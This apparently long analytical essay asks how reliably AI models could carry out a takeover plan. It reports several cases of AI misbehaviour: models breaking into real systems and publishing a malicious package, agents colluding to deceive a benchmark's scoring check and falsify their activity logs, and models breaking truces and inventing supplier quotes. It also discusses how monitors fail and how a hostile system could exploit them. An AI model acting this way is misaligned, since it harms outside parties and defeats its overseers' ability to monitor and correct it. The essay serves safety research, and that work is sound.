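Breaking into a computer network is one of the few parts of a takeover plan that researchers can test from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with their own machines, accounts and security controls. A model must carry out a long sequence of actions over hours or days without human help. AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which a model breaks into a program or machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

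### From a weak network to a hardened one

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

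If every step is necessary and equally reliable, a 30% success rate over 32 steps means 3.7% of steps go wrong beyond repair, and a 60% success rate means 1.6% do. But ten attempts are too few to show that the model improved, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth.

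| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, who also describes the test conditions. Several of them made the task easier:

- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
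- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which might otherwise have made them refuse.
- A setup error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

The network was also small and had no real users. But AISI noted that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

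A model can succeed in all 12 runs even if its true success rate is below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 94% would have about an even chance of doing so, and one with a rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance.

### Would short tests have predicted the change?

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Results on short tasks would have helped predict which models would do best, but not such a large change.

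In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to gentic.news. They were the only two models that had completed the range The Last Ones. GPT-5.4, which had not completed it, scored 52.4%. The short tasks therefore separated the models that sometimes completed the range from one that had not. They were less useful for comparing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 scored higher but completed the range in only 2 of 10 attempts (3 of 10 by another account).

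The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short challenges. These are the average success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

In hindsight, the first two rows fit the change on Zero Energy. A system with an 85% success rate per step completes a 30-step chain less than 1% of the time, compared with 74% for a system with a 99% success rate. But a score of 100% doesn't show how small the remaining error rate is, and the outcome of a long attack depends heavily on that rate.

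Other short tests gave conflicting evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. The same model scored 39.0% when the test used flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. A forecaster who saw only the first score would have expected success on Zero Energy, while one who saw only the other two would probably have expected failure.

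The ExploitGym score may also be misleadingly low. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. If that share holds for the tasks GPT-6 Astra was given, its score of 42.4% means it solved roughly 60–70% of the possible ones.

The size of the change suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had a systematic weakness. Suppose its true success rate on Zero Energy was 6% and GPT-6 Astra's was 94%. If every step were equally likely to fail, the per-step error rate would have to fall about 45-fold to produce this change, however many steps the attack has. The time horizon would also have to grow 45-fold, which would take about 20 months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. But OpenAI was still testing Sol in July and had GPT-6 Astra by September.

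A simpler explanation is that Sol nearly always failed at one or a few necessary steps that the newer models could do. AISI's description of the successful runs supports this. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Removing one systematic failure can raise a system's success rate from near zero to near 100% even if its other errors hardly change. Anyone reassured by a model's repeated failure at such a test should therefore find out where it fails.

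The models barely improved at evading detection, but this did not limit them on Zero Energy because nobody was trying to stop them. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so AISI and Irregular evidently use the word for different levels of protection.

### Abilities needed for self-replication

A system that could run copies of itself on machines outside its developer's control would be much harder to shut down. AISI's RepliBench benchmark, published in April 2025, measures four abilities this would require: obtaining resources, copying the model's own weights (its trained parameters) out of the system that holds them, installing a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

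Models from early 2025 could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks at financial and cloud companies, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. RepliBench concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. With the hardest version of each task, it reached that level in 9 groups.

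This measures capability much better than reliability, because a system needs only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If a system had a 6.7% chance at each of the four abilities and had to use all of them in one uninterrupted attempt, it would succeed about 0.002% of the time. If it could make ten attempts at each and recognise when one had worked, it would succeed about 6% of the time. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether failed attempts have consequences. A cloud company might reject a false identity and do nothing more, whereas a failed attempt to copy weights might lead the developer to shut the system down.

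Later models have also had trouble with identity checks. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of a long session trying to open an account on a real website during a test that should not have given it internet access.

### Skilled attacks based on bad judgment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

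In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. It reached the internet by its thirtieth action and soon decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. PyPI required an email address, so the model tried to get a phone number to register one and looked for money to pay for it. Both efforts failed, but after hundreds of actions it found an email provider that did not require a phone number.

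Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

Mythos 5 described the internet as a simulation throughout this work. Anthropic later showed each result from the session separately to other instances of the same model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. Those instances judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the session, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

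The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic asked the other instances a direct question and nobody asked the model one during the session, but the difference is very large. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test of whether it can recognise a real computer system, but it failed to use that ability for most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions.

One reason may be that an instruction that works in a short test can lose much of its effect after a few more steps. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session and inserted a reminder about which systems the task covered, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time.

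The model may not have been honestly mistaken. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but not significantly less likely to proceed. It dropped its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of the replays with that message, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

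The other models made different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. It made this mistake in four runs, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

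Errors like these could spoil a takeover plan. A system has to distinguish a real opportunity from a test, and one that mistakes a real network for a simulation may not hide its actions. Claude did not try to hide its actions in these incidents.

But the errors did not stop the models from entering real systems, and Mythos 5's mistaken belief that its environment was simulated would have made it harder to catch. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated too. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

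Newer models make such errors less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

The break-ins are weaker evidence of technical skill than the Zero Energy results. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, in most cases by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

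### A check that did not exist

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

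The agents were taking the ExploitGym benchmark, and many had impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not use this method, because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scoring system would check how they obtained the flag. Most of the activity on the board over the next few days concerned ways to deceive or tamper with this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

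METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

Their belief was reasonable given what they had read, and caution about a possible check is often sensible. But the mistake had serious consequences, and having more agents did not correct it. Majority voting would not have helped either, because the agents shared a source and repeated its implications to one another. A group of copies planning a takeover could also agree on a false belief about how humans were monitoring them. Overestimating the monitoring would waste their time, and underestimating it might let humans discover them.

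The agents' coordination was impressive in other respects. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Together they reached several goals that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some learned to falsify parts of their own activity records. About 7% of the records METR examined contained such changes, all apparently small tests. But coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and some agents crashed their own systems during experiments. By July 13, they had not found a general way to deceive the scoring system.

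About 95% of the agents were instances of an unreleased OpenAI model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore took part in a successful attack on a real company, although it never solved Zero Energy. The cases are very different, because the Sol agents had help from hundreds of other agents and the group had found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. But a model that fails on a hardened test network may still be able to harm a less protected target.

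METR also used Sol to analyse the records, which were too long for people to read. The model overlooked a large amount of data when making one chart, and another time it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects other errors to remain in its findings. It judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

### Defenders, months of work and physical resources

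Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had defenders who responded, and defenders' responses can vary greatly. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into two organisations. A water facility quickly detected and stopped the attack, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The attackers were people, but an AI system would face the same range of responses.

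All of this work was also short compared with many takeover plans. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs on Zero Energy, but the median run took 42.6 hours, and six months of continuous work would be about 100 times as long. Those 11 successes are compatible with a success rate of either 94% or 99.9% per 42.6 hours. If the risk of a fatal error is constant over time, the model's chance of going six months without one would be about 0.2% at the first rate and 90% at the second.

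The models did all of this work through computers. Cooling Tower simulates the controls of an industrial plant, but a model can complete it without buying equipment, finding a building or persuading anyone to make repairs.

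## How reliable are systems when people and rivals respond to them?

No person or AI system defended the Zero Energy network while the models attacked it. During a takeover attempt, banks, officials, security teams and other AI systems would react, and some would look for weaknesses. A system can have a very low error rate on a fixed test and still lose to an opponent who finds a situation it handles badly. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. Running a business is closer to the work in a takeover plan, and AI models have run both simulated and real businesses.

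### Rare errors that an opponent can find

The error rate on a static task is an average over the cases the testers included, which nobody chose to exploit the system's weaknesses. An opponent does choose cases for that purpose, so the system's performance depends on the worst case the opponent can find and bring about.

Suppose an AI system that handles payments wrongly approves one in every thousand kinds of request. If it receives 100 requests of randomly chosen kinds, it has about a 10% chance of making a wrong payment. A thief who knows which kind it wrongly approves gets a payment every time. A static test would give the system an error rate of 0.1%, which doesn't predict how often the thief would succeed.

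The thief first has to find the weak point. With a private copy of the system, the thief could try one kind of request after another until one worked, which would take about 1,000 attempts on average. Otherwise, the thief would have to experiment on the real system. If each failed attempt had a 1% chance of alerting the bank, the thief would have about a 9% chance of finding the weak point before alerting the bank.

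In a takeover attempt, the developer and the system would each look for the other's weak points. The developer could test copies of the system as often as it liked, provided it still controlled its own computers and knew roughly what to look for. The system could not rehearse against a copy of a government, but it could practise on a stolen copy of the software that monitors it.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

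KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself, and always having an equally strong opponent could plausibly have removed any weakness a rival could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a second program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but not see its internal workings.

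The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule against such passes and trained another attacker, which found a different way to win by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture.

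The second attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but the attacker itself loses to amateurs. Human experts can learn its strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions before each move. The failure is systematic, so more search or a vote among copies of KataGo would not reliably fix it.

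In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had made the first by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each version.

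| Go program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on examples of the attack (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on more examples (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The training did protect KataGo against attacks it had already faced. The version trained on examples never lost to the original attacker, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers. The training also made new attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the December 2023 version lost 65% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move but 27% when it examined 65,536. One attacker trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per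 move and 4% when it examined 4,096.

People can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack in all its forms. KataGo learned to handle particular examples but then lost to slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely remaining cause, since the new type of network had the same flaw.

KataGo's ordinary results had not revealed this weakness. KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. So a system could be very good at hacking or persuasion on average and still have a flaw that a much weaker opponent could exploit.

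Such a flaw may be harder to find in time to stop a takeover. The attackers trained against a fixed version of KataGo for as many games as they needed. Nobody could practise against a takeover plan without knowing what it was, and a system that noticed it was losing might change its approach. Humans may also rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If those monitors have flaws like KataGo's, a hostile system could find them.

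### A year of simulated business

Unlike Go, which has simple rules and one opponent, running a business involves dealing with many people over a long period, most of them neither friends nor enemies. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business in which a model has to stock the machine, set prices and stay profitable. Each decision is easy, but performance often got worse over a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that every model tested had runs that went wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or repeated the same actions in a loop. The models made these errors without anyone tricking them.

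Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* added difficult suppliers and customers. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and deliver another, honest suppliers bargain hard, and customers demand refunds. A model starts with $500 and operates for one simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Its score is the money it has at the end.

The best models no longer lose track as the year goes on. Andon Labs finds that they tend to use their tools at a steady rate and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. They still make far less than they could. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in September 2026, at $15,515, while Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. No person is known to have made that much.

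General test scores would not have predicted Astra's lead. Three models had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in early September, according to *Fable 5.1 leads the only clean cross-model index*, Keenable's compilation of test results.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
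| Grok 4.6 | 61 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The averages come from only five runs per model, and runs can differ a lot. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 with a margin of $2,094, so its lead of about $250 over the older Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. Astra's lead over the other two models in the table is much larger than the margins.

In June, coding scores would have been misleading about which model would make more money. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists scores of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 41.3% for Opus 4.7 on a software engineering test. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 made less money than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

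Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had found a similar decline in May. The drop was so large that the company at first suspected a fault in its benchmark. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, links the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. If that was the cause, a developer's choice about one kind of training can matter more to this work than a general improvement in the model. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without that part.

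Over longer periods, newer models do make more money. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record balances, which rise by $822 a month, and the line explains 95% of the variation. But the fit includes only models that set a record, which makes progress look steadier than it was because it leaves out newer models that did worse than their predecessors, including Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

A final balance also doesn't show why a model earned that amount. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate machines at several sites, makes this point about business simulations and also measures particular parts of the work. A model that ends with $9,000 might have negotiated well but forgotten to restock, or restocked on time but negotiated badly. These two weaknesses would have very different effects on a takeover plan.

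### Rivals, truces and broken promises

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location, and each model has its own score. They can undercut one another, trade, or agree to keep prices up.

Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a business alone, but Sol won when they competed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes to get better prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. Sol broke two, and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Over six games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still finished ahead.

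Fable 5 was also willing to scheme but did poorly. Across five games, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, and it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. It finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These games show that a model can be willing to deceive and conspire without being good at profiting from it, though five or six games are too few to tell whether the scheming itself cost money.

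Results from working alone sometimes carry over to competition. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from about $5,200 when they worked alone to $2,400 when they competed.

The simulated people were easy to mistreat. When a model reported a problem to management, it always got the same automatic reply. Opus 5 reasoned in one game that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty, and Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because the customer was part of a simulation. Real customers can dispute a charge, complain publicly or call the police, so dishonesty that goes unpunished in the Arena could be a serious error outside it.

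### Shops with real customers

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic later said that employees had goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the model had claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

By December 2025, newer models, better software and stricter procedures had made the shop profitable, but The Decoder reported that people could still manipulate it and that it still made legal errors. The shop may have been profitable because customers did not manipulate it enough to cancel out the improvements.

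In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, one AI agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 to start, and a second acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was ruined. Reporters manipulated the system into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The second agent did not prevent this, as one would expect if similar arguments work on both agents.

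Andon Labs then moved on to larger businesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm and lost about $6,000 in a few months, not counting fixed costs. It ordered too much from suppliers, and Petersson says it was also easy to fool. When one customer wrote that they had been promised a 99% discount and asked how to use it, the model told them to mention it to the barista.

GPT-5.5 took over the café and was much harder to manipulate. But it also refused an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, which Petersson thinks might have been a worthwhile deal. The café's results improved, but the change of model may not be the only reason, because the publicity around the café's opening had also ended. A system that needed human accomplices would face the same trade-off, since it would have to trust some people to get any help but might recruit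 an investigator if it trusted them too readily.

GPT-5.5 made its strangest mistake without anyone tricking it. When Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that there were no sales at other times, but the café had never been open then. A system planning a takeover could make the same error by concluding that nobody was investigating it because it had seen no investigators.

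The reported failures therefore have several causes, and arithmetic is not a prominent one. Forgotten orders and misread schedules were common in the early simulations. In the cases of the tungsten cubes, the newsroom giveaway and the café discount, people talked a model into a bad deal. The mistakes over opening hours and excess stock were errors of judgement that did not depend on an opponent. Maths or coding tests might reveal some of the memory errors, but nobody in those tests tries to get the model to give something away.

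Each of these businesses ran only once, so they can't show how often a model would repeat a mistake. Andon Labs has started copying the full history of a real business into a simulation and replaying one moment many times. It did this after a radio station run by a Gemini model played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays for each model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gemini's reasoning sometimes included the song's history, but the model still played it.

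The two failing models would look almost the same if a listener could repeat the request. If Gemini's choices are independent, five requests would give the listener a 97% chance of hearing the song at least once. An opponent who can repeat an attempt can therefore make a random failure nearly certain.

### Starting a business from nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested three of the newest models on businesses they had to think up themselves. Each model ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had bank accounts, payment systems, web hosting and the ability to create other agents. They could not contact strangers uninvited, and they had to deliver within 24 hours.

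| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. That is a sensible way to limit losses, but it would not raise money for a takeover plan that needed it. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost more money. The two models held the top two places on the Intelligence Index in November, and those rankings did not predict the difference in their sales.

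The trial lasted 77 hours, which is very little time to start a business, and it had no human comparison group. Many people would also have lost money in the first three days. The trial is better evidence that these models can't quickly make a profit on $1,000 under strict rules than it is evidence of what they could earn in a year.

Looser rules did not help in an earlier trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and spent about $3,200, mostly on their own running costs. Almost all of them chose to stay idle for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

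The models that did act provoked a response within three days, and none of them earned any money. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts on a technology forum and sent them so much spam that one user started a public thread about it.

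## Does the cause of an error tell us whether it will recur elsewhere?

When Bottleneck Labs told models to make money, most of them stayed idle for most of three days. They may have had no workable idea for a business, or they may have made little effort to find one. Models that can't find a way to earn money would struggle to fund a takeover plan, but models that made little effort might try harder for a goal of their own.

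A system's errors on narrow tasks are reassuring only if whatever causes them would also operate during a takeover attempt. That depends on the cause. Suppose a system fails 20% of the tasks an office gives it. If it fails only because it can't read handwriting, it would make no such errors in a plan without handwritten documents. If its failures are random, it would probably make errors in other work too, but it could catch many of them by repeating the work. If it fails because it skips tedious steps that nobody checks, the errors might mostly disappear once those steps mattered to its own aim.

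### Missing abilities and quirks of format

A missing ability causes errors only in the steps that need it, but some abilities are needed in almost every step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. In one test it covers, GPT-4 had to plan multi-day trips that met many constraints. It met individual constraints far more often than all of them together, and only 0.6% of its final plans succeeded. Most steps of a takeover plan would also have several constraints, such as being affordable and hard to trace.

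Later reasoning models succeeded on about 10% of the trips, and on about 65% when researchers combined them with separate programs that checked the plans. A tool can therefore make up for part of a missing ability. But someone has to state the constraints precisely enough for a program to check them, which is easy for a budget and very hard for a requirement such as not making a bank suspicious.

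Albayaydh and colleagues sort failures by the stage of work at which they occur, such as choosing a tool or making a plan, but the stage doesn't reveal the cause. In one study they cover, models tended to make up a plausible value when a user left out information that a tool required. The models could have asked the user, so this looks more like a bad habit than a missing ability, and it could recur at any step where information is incomplete.

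Some errors come from the form in which a model receives or produces text. Language models process text as tokens rather than individual letters, so a model may miscount the letters in "committee" even if it can write a correct program that counts them. A takeover plan would rarely require counting letters, and a system could use such a program when it did.

The format of a model's output can also affect how often it makes errors. On a test that required several function calls, models using a dedicated format for calls made the wrong number of them about 77 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote the calls as ordinary text. An error rate measured in only one of these formats would poorly predict the rate in the other, even for the same kind of work.

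### Random errors and the "hot mess" study

Random errors can occur at almost any step, so they are likely to occur in a takeover plan too. But a system can sometimes average them out. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias did not change. If bias contributes 0.02 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.08, averaging eight answers cuts the total from 0.10 to 0.03.

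An agent usually can't try an action several times and keep the best attempt, because it can't undo the effects of each one. It can write 30 drafts of an email before sending one, but then it has to choose the best draft. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which making more attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not identify the attempt that had worked.

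Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to the options. Bias² measures how far the model's average prediction is from the correct answer, and variance measures how far its individual predictions are from that average. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

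For coding tasks, each of the model's programs gets 1 for every test it passes and 0 for every test it fails. If the programs pass a particular test in a share p of runs, the average error on that test is 1 − p. It divides into bias² and variance as follows:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

On a single test, error-incoherence (variance divided by error) equals the pass rate, p. A model that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time has 0.9, although their variance is the same. The measure can therefore rise just because a model has improved, which makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret.

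This arithmetic is less of a problem for the finding that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning. Models generally do worse on questions that take more reasoning, which by itself would tend to lower error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, dividing each model's answers into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer-reasoning group. They found the same pattern when they divided coding runs by the number of actions.

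Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make several look plausible. The difference would then come from the questions, not from a weakness in the models. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A run may go on unusually long because the model is already having difficulty.

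The evidence about model size is weaker. Besides the mixed results for Qwen3, the paper relies on an artificial task and an opinion survey. In the artificial task, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. In the survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

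### What critics made of the study

The pseudonymous writer RobertM published the most detailed criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, in February 2026. RobertM objects that, by the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent although it would hardly ever fail, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

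One of the paper's researchers agreed in the comments that "coherence" was a confusing name. The study measured only whether errors were consistent across separate attempts. It did not measure how many errors a model made or whether errors within one attempt tended to occur together, both of which matter more to the success of a long plan.

Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologised for the hastily written blog summary and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that the link between task length and error-incoherence was extremely robust, and that two of the three main comparisons of intelligence with incoherence showed a clear positive relationship. Those two, the survey and the artificial task, are weak grounds for a forecast about a takeover plan. The survey measured opinions, and an organisation can become less coherent and more powerful at the same time. One reader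 gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees.

They also disagreed about systems that hide a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein counts such a system's failures as bias, because it consistently produces an outcome its developers don't want. RobertM told another reader that a deceptive system would look friendly and incoherent during the tests. Sohl-Dickstein's classification works only if researchers can observe the outcome the system is aiming for, and the study's tests of science, coding and stated attitudes would not reveal a hidden goal.

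Variation between attempts can also be useful. Another reader noted that the best strategy in many competitive games is to choose moves at random. A system might similarly use a different method in each takeover attempt to make itself harder to stop. Its behaviour would then look inconsistent even though its aim had not changed.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* tries to trace the pattern of errors to its causes. It suggests that a model may lose track of information it received earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have everything it needs and still choose wrongly. Researchers could test for the first cause by repeating the relevant information just before the decision, and for the second by prompting the model to gather more information. Failures that persisted after both changes would probably have the third cause.

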